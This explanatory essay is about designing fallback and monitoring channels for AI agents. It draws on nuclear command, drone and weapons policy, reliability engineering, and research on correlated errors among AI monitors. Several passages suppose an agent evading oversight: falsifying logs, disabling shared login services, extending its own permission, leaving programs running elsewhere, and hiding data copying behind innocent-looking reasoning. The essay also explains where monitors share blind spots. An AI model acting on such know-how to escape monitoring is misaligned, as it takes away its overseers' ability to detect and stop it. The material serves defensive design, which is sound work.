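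From the late 1950s, US Strategic Air Command bomber crews could take off on a warning of attack and fly to a set point outside Soviet territory, but they had to turn back unless they received a valid coded order to go on. This rule let commanders launch bombers early to save them from destruction on the ground, even though the warning might be false. However, an enemy could prevent the attack by blocking the order. The Air Force accepted that risk rather than depend on a recall message that might not arrive.

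A surprise attack on Britain could kill everyone entitled to give orders to its missile submarines. Each new prime minister therefore handwrites a letter for each of the four submarines, and the crew locks it in a safe. The captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. Captains reportedly check several signs first, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The contents are secret, but the options are thought to include retaliating, not retaliating, and leaving the decision to the captain. An enemy gains much less by cutting the links under this system, because the loss of contact puts an earlier instruction into effect.

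These rules differ because the people who wrote them feared different things. The bomber rule guards against an attack that nobody ordered, and the letters guard against an enemy who hopes to escape retaliation by killing the people who could order it. When choosing a rule for silence, it helps to ask who could cause the silence and what they would gain.

Drones add a practical difficulty, because an aircraft can't simply stop. When a drone loses its link, it usually follows a routine that its operators set before takeoff. It may circle for a while in case the signal returns, then fly home or to a chosen landing place. This routine can fail too, because many drones navigate home by satellite, and an enemy who is jamming the radio link may well be jamming the satellite signal.

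### The lost-communications clause in US weapons policy

For ten years, US policy had an explicit rule about communications failures for some armed drones. The rule appeared in the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covered uncrewed platforms carrying semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected. If communications were degraded or lost, such a weapon could not choose new targets, but it could still attack one that an authorized operator had already chosen.

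The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, omits that clause but has a broader rule. Weapons must complete their attacks within limits of time, area and other conditions that match what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. This rule applies whether or not the weapon has lost its link, so one that loses contact but stays within its limits may continue.

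Some of the old protection survives indirectly, because the department has in effect replaced a ban with a review. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, so a drone designed to pick its own targets whenever its link drops would count as autonomous in that mode. It would usually need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although some defensive systems are exempt and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

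The change attracted little comment. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and criticized several deletions, including a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. It did not mention the lost-communications clause. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the department had removed the word "control" from that phrase for technical accuracy. The new directive still requires protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that unauthorized parties could cause by interfering.

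Congress may add to these rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defense bill that a Senate committee finished in June would require ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and adequate monitoring data. Manual control would be of little use to a remote operator whose link is down, so the draft would not by itself settle what a weapon should do when it loses contact.

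Armed forces also face pressure to let weapons keep operating after they lose contact. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming more important as the United States prepares for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If every drone gave up its mission on losing contact, an enemy could defend itself just by jamming. An AI company whose agent is writing software has a much weaker reason to let it continue unsupervised. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such agents, and it excludes even military systems that operate in cyberspace.

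### Stop commands and expiring permission

Operators of AI agents can similarly choose what an agent does when it receives no messages. An agent controlled by a stop command keeps running until the command arrives, while an agent with an expiring permission can run only for a short time after each renewal. A train driver's dead man's handle works in the second way, because the train brakes if the driver lets go. Proposals for AI chips that need a regularly renewed license apply this idea to hardware.

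The main reason to prefer an expiring permission to a stop command is that the permission runs out even when the channel is completely blocked, whether by a broken cable, an outside attacker or the agent itself. An operator can overcome random faults by repeating a stop command. If 1% of messages go missing, each independently of the others, three copies will all fail to arrive only once in a million attempts. But if someone cuts or blocks the channel, none of the copies will arrive, however many the operator sends, and the agent will keep running.

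It also stops copies that the operators have forgotten, such as the version of the research model that OpenAI overlooked in July. If each copy had needed fresh permission to keep running, any that nobody renewed would have stopped without anyone having to look for it.

This works only if the agent can't extend its own permission. The timer should run somewhere the agent doesn't control, such as in the service that supplies its computing power or issues its credentials, because a misbehaving agent can ignore an instruction to stop when the time is up. Even a well-placed timer would not stop a program that the agent had already left running on somebody else's server.

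A renewal should also show that the agent's behavior has been checked. If a script sends one every minute whatever happens, the renewals show only that the script is working, and permission would continue even when the monitor couldn't see what the agent was doing. Asking a person to approve each renewal may not be much better, since approval can become a habit, as it did for users of Claude Code. A stronger design would renew permission only after a monitor had received and checked the agent's latest actions, and would regularly ask a person to look at something specific.

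Expiry could restrict an AI agent in stages instead of killing the process, much as drones circle before they fly home. After one missed renewal, the agent might finish its current step but start nothing new, as under the old weapons clause. After several, it would pause and save its work, and after an hour it would lose its credentials. An agent halfway through moving a database might need to finish or undo the move first, since stopping in the middle could do more damage than a few extra minutes of running.

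### How often would an agent stop for no reason?

A permission that expires quickly limits how long an agent can run unsupervised, but it also makes needless stops more likely. If the operator sends a renewal every minute, each renewal has an independent 1% chance of being lost, and the agent stops after three losses in a row, then the chance of losing any three given renewals is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the agent should stop needlessly about once every two years.

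The exact average is slightly over a million minutes. If p is the chance of losing a message and the agent stops after n misses in a row, the average wait for a spurious stop is (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ) renewals, so even a small change in n changes it greatly.

| Misses in a row before stopping | Longest time an agent runs after its last renewal | Average time between spurious stops |
|---|---|---|
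| 1 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 1 week |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 1.9 years |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 192 years |

On these figures, three misses looks like a good compromise for a single agent. If an operator deliberately withholds renewals, the agent will stop within two to three minutes, depending on when the last one arrived. Some agents can do a lot of harm in that time, so the operator would still want a stop command for emergencies. A company with 1,000 agents on independent links would have about ten spurious stops a week. If all the agents shared one link, the company would have a spurious stop about once every two years, but it would stop all 1,000 agents at once.

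Real losses tend to come in bursts, because when a server restarts or a cable fails, every message is lost until the link works again. If the overall loss rate is still 1%, but each lost renewal is followed by another loss 10% of the time, the average time between spurious stops falls from 1.9 years to about eight days. At 50%, it falls to about 13 hours. The operator therefore needs to know how long outages usually last as well as how many messages are lost overall. If most outages last five minutes, a three-minute limit will stop the agent during most of them.

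The operator could instead send each renewal over two paths, as nuclear forces do with their orders. If each path loses 1% of messages and the paths fail independently, both copies are lost once in 10,000 renewals. The agent could then stop after just two misses, and a false stop would happen about once every 190 years. The second path adds much less protection if the same fault can cut both. It also gives an attacker another way to send a forged renewal, since the agent needs only one valid copy to keep running.

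## When do two channels fail independently?

Two channels fail independently if the failure of one makes it no more likely that the other has failed. An operator can multiply their failure rates only if this condition holds, as in the earlier example of renewals sent over two paths. In practice, two channels usually share something that can disable both.

Suppose each channel is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the outages are independent, both channels will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. But if staff reach both channels through the same login service, and outages of that service account for nine of the 88 hours, both channels will be down together for at least nine hours a year, about ten times as long as if the outages were independent.

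### The beta-factor model

Engineers often estimate this effect with the beta-factor model, which divides a channel's failures into those from its own faults and those from a common cause that disables every channel at once. Let p be the probability that a channel fails when needed, and β (beta) the share of its failures that have a common cause. The channel then fails from its own faults with probability (1 − β)p and from the common cause with probability βp. Two channels both fail if their own faults coincide or the common cause occurs:

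P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

The sum is very slightly too high because it double-counts the rare cases when both events happen. In the login example, p is 0.01 and β is about 0.1, so the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 for independent channels. Over 90% of that total comes from the login service.

A third channel behind the same login service barely helps, because the first term becomes a cube and almost disappears but the second stays at 0.001.

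| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Common causes account for most joint failures once β is larger than about p. A small shared weakness therefore matters more when the channels are otherwise very reliable. If each channel fails only one time in 10,000, a β of 0.01% doubles the rate of joint failure.

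An operator can't get β from the model, but one way to estimate it is to collect cases in which one channel failed and count how often the other failed too. In the login example, the other channel would also fail in about 11% of those cases.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Channels can fail together without sharing any equipment when their designers made similar mistakes, and these are harder to find than a shared login service, which an engineer can see on a system diagram. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s in which several teams write programs from the same specification and a voting system accepts the majority's answer. Its supporters expected programs written separately to fail independently.

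In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

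Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures for that pair would be less than one.

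About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and the shared faults they describe came from misunderstandings of geometry or computer arithmetic. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

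A second program was still well worth having. The published counts imply that a typical program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a randomly chosen pair both failed on about 13. That is roughly 36 times as often as independence would predict but one fifty-fourth as often as one program alone, which corresponds to a β of about 2%. This average would badly mislead anyone who chose the Virginia program with 323 failures and its Irvine counterpart, which would not have caught any of those failures.

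The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other software. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, not that it never works. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some supporters of the method of making inaccurate statements about their work.

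Another obstacle was that writing three versions takes about three times the work. Now that language models write code cheaply, people have begun to experiment with multiple versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if the same model writes every version, a misreading of the requirements may appear in all of them.

### Why hard cases cause joint failures

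*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows mathematically why programmers who never meet can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Of all the programs that people might write for a task, let θ(x) be the fraction that fail on input x, which measures how hard x is. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical program.

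Two programs chosen at random both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. They fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for a realistic task.

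For example, suppose one case in ten is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1% of all cases. Two programs both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of all cases, which is ten times the rate if they failed independently.

The beta-factor model gives almost the same answer for two channels when β is 0.1, but the two models' results differ when a third is added. In this example, a third program cuts the rate of joint failure by another factor of ten, to 0.0001, because a hard case makes each program more likely to fail but not certain to. In the beta-factor model, a third channel makes almost no difference because the common cause disables every channel. Before paying for a third monitor, an operator should therefore find out whether the first two fail together because of shared equipment or hard cases.

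Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs that people develop in deliberately different ways. If methods A and B have average failure rates pA and pB, the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those cases tend to be easy for the other method, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example, if the hard cases for method A were all easy for method B and vice versa, the two programs would never fail together.

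One way to aim for independent failure is functional diversity, in which the channels work on different principles. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical effects. For an AI agent, one channel could read its written reasoning while another measured its network traffic. An agent that copied a huge database while writing innocent-looking reasoning might fool the first channel but not the second. Both might miss an agent that sent a single password to an approved website.

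Showing that joint failures are rare takes a lot of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 4,600 realistic tests without a failure, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000. The same numbers apply to a pair of monitors if a failure is defined as both missing the event. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence for software on which lives depend, because the required failure rates are so low.

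Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Separate teams can't protect against a mistake in the specification they all receive. Both companies used different types of processor in their redundant computers.

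### What nuclear regulators ask for

Several safety systems at nuclear plants have suffered common-cause failures. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) describes an incident in which 76 of a reactor's 185 supposedly independent control rods did not go in fully. In reactors of this type, water left in the pipework that drains the rod drives could block the rods. At one plant, all four sensors for detecting this water also failed because they had poor contact with the pipe.

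Mechanical parts with the same flaw often fail at different times because they wear at different rates, giving staff a chance to notice the pattern. Wyman and Johnson worried more about identical software, since copies that receive the same inputs will hit the same bug at about the same time. Identical copies can still help if they are in different states. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines and survived 82% of software failures.

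Reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assess digital safety systems using the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), now in its ninth revision. It has four main points:

1. The plant must look for ways in which a common-cause failure could disable its digital systems, in as much depth as the risk warrants.
2. It must analyze what each such failure would do, using realistic assumptions, an estimate of the risk, or both.
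3. It must show that it can prevent the failure or limit the damage, or that the risk is very small. Otherwise, it must provide a diverse backup.
4. The control room must have separate displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the plant can achieve the same level of safety in another way.

The backup can be automatic or manual, and can do a different job from the system it replaces. For example, a nuclear plant can rely on an existing second reactor shutdown system if the same fault would not disable both. If the plant relies on an operator instead, it must show that the operator can reliably act in time. The manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the fault could affect. By the same logic, a stop command for an AI agent should not pass through the software that runs the agent.

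Under the NRC's criteria for diversity within a system, the diverse parts should also not depend on a shared power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could disable the safety function. Nor should they share maintenance tools that could affect both. For AI monitors, such a tool might be the program that installs updates, since one bad update could disable every monitor.

A plant can do without diversity if it tests a simple system completely, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. Nobody could do this for an AI model that reads free text. The NRC may also accept other solutions, such as a timer that puts equipment into a safe state without relying on the main software. An expiring permission for an AI agent works similarly.

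Earlier rules always required a nuclear plant to have a diverse backup if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function. The new revision lets a plant argue that the failure adds too little risk to justify one. To qualify, the failure must add less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, and less than one in ten million to the yearly chance of a large early release of radioactive material. An AI developer would struggle to use this option because it has no comparable record for estimating how often its agents will cause serious harm.

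The NRC's older method for analyzing these systems lists six kinds of diversity: in design, equipment, function, signals, software and people. Plants struggled to tell which combinations would satisfy the regulator. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* tries to answer this with three broad strategies. The most thorough uses fundamentally different technologies, such as an analog system to back up a digital one. The next uses different kinds of digital technology, such as an ordinary processor and a chip with its logic built into the circuits. The last uses different designs of the same technology, such as two makes of processor.

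Two AI monitors built on models from different companies would resemble the last strategy, while a monitor paired with a simple limit on network traffic would be closer to the first. The NRC report also includes a way to score a system's diversity, but the 2024 guidance warns that nobody has benchmarked the scores and that a plant shouldn't rely on them alone.

### When the backup is better than the parts it shares

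Calculations that leave out the equipment two diverse channels share can make the pair look far more reliable than it is. In Nuclear Engineering International, the nuclear consultant John Bickel gives the example of a reactor design in which the main shutdown logic supposedly failed once in 100,000 demands and its diverse backup once in 10,000. Multiplying these gives one failure in a billion demands. But both systems shut down the reactor by inserting the same control rods, and Bickel thinks a common fault would jam the rods at least once in a million demands.

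Bickel suggests a simple formula for the chance that a shutdown fails:

P(shutdown fails) = (sensors + logic + switchgear) × operator + control rods

Each word stands for the probability that the item it names fails. The operator can compensate for a failure of the sensors, logic or switchgear, but not for jammed rods. With Bickel's figures for the other parts, logic that fails once in 100,000 demands gives about 2.4 failed shutdowns per million demands. Logic that fails once in a billion demands only reduces this to about 2.3.

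Operating records also suggest that software may not be the main problem. Bickel reviewed reports from seven plants that used an early computer-based protection system. Errors in calibration, hardware and data handling caused more than 30 times as many common-cause failures as hidden software errors. The only hidden software error would have made the program keep using the last good reading indefinitely if both a sensor and its backup failed. Reviewers found it after the program had run for more than 2,700 hours, before it caused any harm.

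This is good evidence about a particular protection system but much weaker evidence about AI monitors, whose job is far less well defined. The point about shared parts still applies. If two excellent monitors depend on one stop command that fails one time in 100, improving the monitors won't make the agent any more likely to stop.

Adding diversity everywhere would also be expensive. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating how much each common-cause failure adds to a plant's overall risk, so that engineers can spend money on the ones that add the most. Good estimates are hard to get for failures that have rarely or never happened.

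### Aeroperú flight 603

On the night of October 2, 1996, a Boeing 757 took off from Lima with tape over some of its static ports, the small openings that sense outside air pressure. Workers had taped them over to clean the plane and forgotten to remove the tape. As a result, the instruments gave the pilots false altitudes and speeds, and contradictory warnings that the plane was flying too fast and too slowly.

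As a fallback, the pilots asked air traffic controllers for the plane's altitude. The controllers had their own radar, staff and screens, but their altitude reading came from the same pressure sensors as the cockpit instruments. That kind of radar does not measure altitude and instead relies on the figure the plane's transponder sends. The controllers told the pilots they were at about 9,700 feet when they were almost at sea level. The plane hit the Pacific, killing all 70 people on board.

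The controllers' altitude reading appeared to confirm the pilots' own, but both came from the same source. The plane also had a radio altimeter, a channel that did not depend on air pressure. It measured height by bouncing radio waves off the surface below, and the ground-proximity system used that measurement to warn the crew that they were too low. The crew had good reason to be confused, since several other warnings that night were false.

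An AI company might check a monitor's report against an activity dashboard. If both take their data from the same log and the agent has falsified it, the dashboard will match the report even though the data is false. Operators need to know where each reading came from before treating a match as confirmation.

### The Rogers outage

The 2022 network outage at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, disabled a command channel as well as sensing channels. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a study for Canada's telecommunications regulator (the CRTC), traces the outage to a network upgrade early on July 8, when Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the routers at the core of the network. Those routers had no overload protection and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers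 lost service, and the outage lasted about a day.

Rogers had a separate management network for finding and repairing faults, but it ran over the core network that had just failed. Employees working remotely could not reach the routers or read their error logs, and the operations center had no backup connection from another company. The staff also used Rogers phones and internet, so many could not contact one another. Rogers had to send people to remote sites to work on the equipment in person, and it sent SIM cards from competing networks so that staff could communicate.

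Rogers engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. The company had made several changes that night, so they did not know which one to reverse. Its risk software had initially rated the upgrade high-risk but lowered the rating for this stage to low after earlier stages went well, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory first.

Rogers used core routers from one manufacturer and distribution routers, which feed information to them, from another. This did not help, because traffic had to pass through both types. Using different suppliers provides a fallback only if one supplier's equipment can do the job when the other's fails.

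Emergency calls had a fallback that often did not activate. Many phones could have called 911 over a competitor's network, but they did not switch automatically because they could still connect to Rogers's radio masts, even though the network behind the masts was down. Similarly, an AI agent that pauses only when it loses its connection to a monitoring server could keep running if the monitor crashed but the server still replied.

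Rogers has since built a physically separate management network, bought backup connections from other companies for its operations center and other critical sites, and given emergency staff a second means of communication. The CRTC's *General Information* page on the outage reports Rogers's own assessment, from July 2026, that it had carried out all of Xona's recommendations and that the measures were still working.

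### A dependency audit

Operators can look for shared weaknesses before an emergency by tracing everything each channel needs. They follow information from the event they want to detect to the person who will act on it, and commands from that person to the equipment that stops the agent. At each step they list the sensors, data, software, power, network, credentials, suppliers and staff involved, then look for items that appear on both channels' lists.

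In the table's made-up example, the primary channel is a model that reads an agent's transcripts, and the fallback is a network traffic meter.

| Dependency | Transcript monitor | Traffic meter | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Software that records the agent's steps | Counter on a network switch | No |
| Data | Transcript database | Separate traffic log | No |
| Software | AI model | Fixed alarm limits | No |
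| Power | Main data center | Main data center | Yes |
| Network for alerts | Company network | Company network | Yes |
| Credentials | Company login | Company login | Yes |
| Supplier | Company's cloud provider | Switch manufacturer | No |
| Staff | On-call security engineer | Same engineer | Yes |

The two channels can fail together even though they detect trouble in very different ways. If the company network fails, neither alert will reach anyone. If the engineer is asleep or decides that the agent is harmless, both alerts may go unanswered. The developer could send the meter's alerts to a different team over an outside phone network, with login details that do not depend on the company's system.

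Some shared dependencies do little harm. If the agent runs in the same data center as its monitors, a power cut that disables the monitors also stops the agent. Many nuclear reactors are designed on this principle, so that a loss of electrical power releases the control rods and shuts down the reaction. The developer would still need to check that the agent had not left a program running elsewhere, and that the agent could not restart before the monitors did.

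An item that both channels share is more dangerous if the agent can reach it. The beta-factor model treats common causes as chance events, but an agent might deliberately disable a shared login service when operators most need it. An old estimate of β would then be useless. An audit should therefore record who and what can change each shared item, including the agent.

The auditors have to trace each channel's dependencies past the first supplier, because two monitoring companies may rent servers from the same cloud provider, and two phone companies may run their cables through the same tunnel. Most channels share some dependency, if only the national power grid. The auditors can stop when the remaining shared causes of failure are very unlikely or would also stop the agent. They should write down why they accepted each one, as the NRC expects of nuclear plants, and repeat the audit when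 a supplier, login system or monitor changes.

An audit can find shared equipment, but not cases that are hard for both channels. The students in Virginia and Irvine worked on different computers and still forgot the same angle. To find out whether two monitors miss the same events, operators need to give both the same test events and count how often both fail.

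## Do AI monitors make the same mistakes?

Researchers have given many pairs of AI models the same test cases, and the models get the same ones wrong much more often than chance would predict, even when they come from competing companies. A second AI monitor can still catch some of what the first one misses, but an operator who multiplies their error rates will underestimate how often both miss the same thing. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer exam questions or grade text, which differs somewhat from monitoring an agent.

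### How correlation changes the joint error rate

Suppose one monitor misses a fraction p₁ of dangerous actions and another misses p₂. Let ρ (rho) be their error correlation, which is 0 if their misses are unrelated and rises as they miss more of the same actions. Then:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both monitors would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the overlap beyond that. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. At worst, the weaker model makes every error the better one makes, and both are wrong 5% of the time. The table gives the values in between.

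| Error correlation (ρ) | Both monitors miss | Share of the better monitor's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The correlation can't reach 1 in this example because the weaker monitor makes some errors that the better one doesn't. Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the rate at which both monitors err, compared with independent errors.

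### Models from different companies

The obvious way to get a different monitor is to buy one from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps by comparing more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

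Models from the same company or with the same architecture made errors that were more alike. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An operator who checked only the suppliers' names would probably have counted these as two independent monitors.

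*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In another experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark it as correct, which is a concern for developers who build monitors from the same models as their agents.

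Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

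Smaller open-weight models were right only about 66% of the time on the first set, but their errors had an average correlation of just 0.07 with those of the most capable models. If monitors missed dangerous actions at these rates, then by the formula, two of the most capable models would both miss about 4.8% of them, while one capable model and one small model would both miss about 3.6%. The small model would be the better second monitor even though it errs about four times as often.

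However, it would raise a false alarm on about a third of harmless actions. An operator could have the stronger model review the alarms, but that model would then dismiss many of the true alarms about harmful actions it had originally missed.

### Why changing model family may not help

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. Each model judged whether fixed claims were true, and the researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They took each model's verdict from its yes-or-no output and from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

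With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models in the same family and 0.26 for two models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models got wrong fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, the correlation was 0.42 within a family and 0.35 across families, and the share that both models got wrong rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This is because only about half of the joint error came from correlation. The rest came from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which depends on how accurate the models are. Some models that appeared only in the mixed-family pairs were less accurate than average, which cancelled part of the benefit of mixing families. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking whether the two models are related.

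Using probes on activations did not make the models' errors more independent, even though two models could reach the same answer by different internal routes. The probes' errors had a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the text outputs. When the researchers matched how often each method answered yes, the probes reduced joint error from 13.3% to 9.1%, because they were more accurate. The comparison also favors the probes, since the researchers trained them on labeled examples, while the text outputs had no such training.

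The main limitation is that the models judged fixed claims, such as statements about numbers or about whether a film review was positive, rather than monitoring a live agent. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, but they did not test this.

An operator can also detect some of two models' shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, such contradictions revealed 30–78% of the shared errors in text outputs, depending on the dataset. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Finding no contradictions therefore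 doesn't show that two monitors' errors are independent.

### Nine judges worth two votes

If two models aren't enough, an operator could use a larger panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

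A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of k judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

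These sentence pairs were often ambiguous, and each model was wrong about a third of the time, so an operator shouldn't expect the same error rates from monitors. But the panel was worth only two votes even on a task where its majority was right 93% of the time. Assuming human annotators are interchangeable, Kohli estimates that ten of them would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes.

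A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model on the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that were wrong often outvoted those that were right. More independent panels don't always vote more accurately either. Hossain and colleagues combined six of the most capable models with five small ones, which made a panel worth 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the smaller panel's was right 93.3% of the time.

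Instead of having a panel of monitors vote, the operator could act whenever any one of them raises an alarm. This keeps every alarm, true or false. If 15 monitors each independently flagged 1% of harmless actions, the panel would flag 14% of them. Correlation between the false alarms would help here, because staff could dismiss several about the same action at once.

### Running the same monitor again

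The easiest way to get a second opinion is to run the same monitor twice, since language models can give different answers to the same input. Whether this helps depends on why the monitor missed an action. Suppose it catches 70% of the attacks in a test. If every miss were random, a second run would catch 70% of the remaining attacks, raising the total to 91%. If the monitor always missed the same 30%, more runs would not raise the total.

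Real monitors probably fall between these extremes. For example, a monitor might always catch 60% of attacks, always miss 20%, and catch the other 20% half the time. It would still catch 70% on average, but a second run would raise that only to 75%, and further runs could never raise it above 80%. Eckhardt and Lee's model of programs that fail on the same hard cases applies here too, with runs in place of programs.

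These monitors all score 70%, so a tester who runs each attack only once can't tell them apart. The tester has to repeat each attack several times and check whether each monitor misses the same ones every time.

Some indirect evidence suggests that small changes to a monitor won't remove its blind spots. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' sampling more random, but each time the nine judges together were still worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the figure to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a small model that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within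 a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new prompt for the same family helped less than adding a model from another family.

### A chain of Claude models

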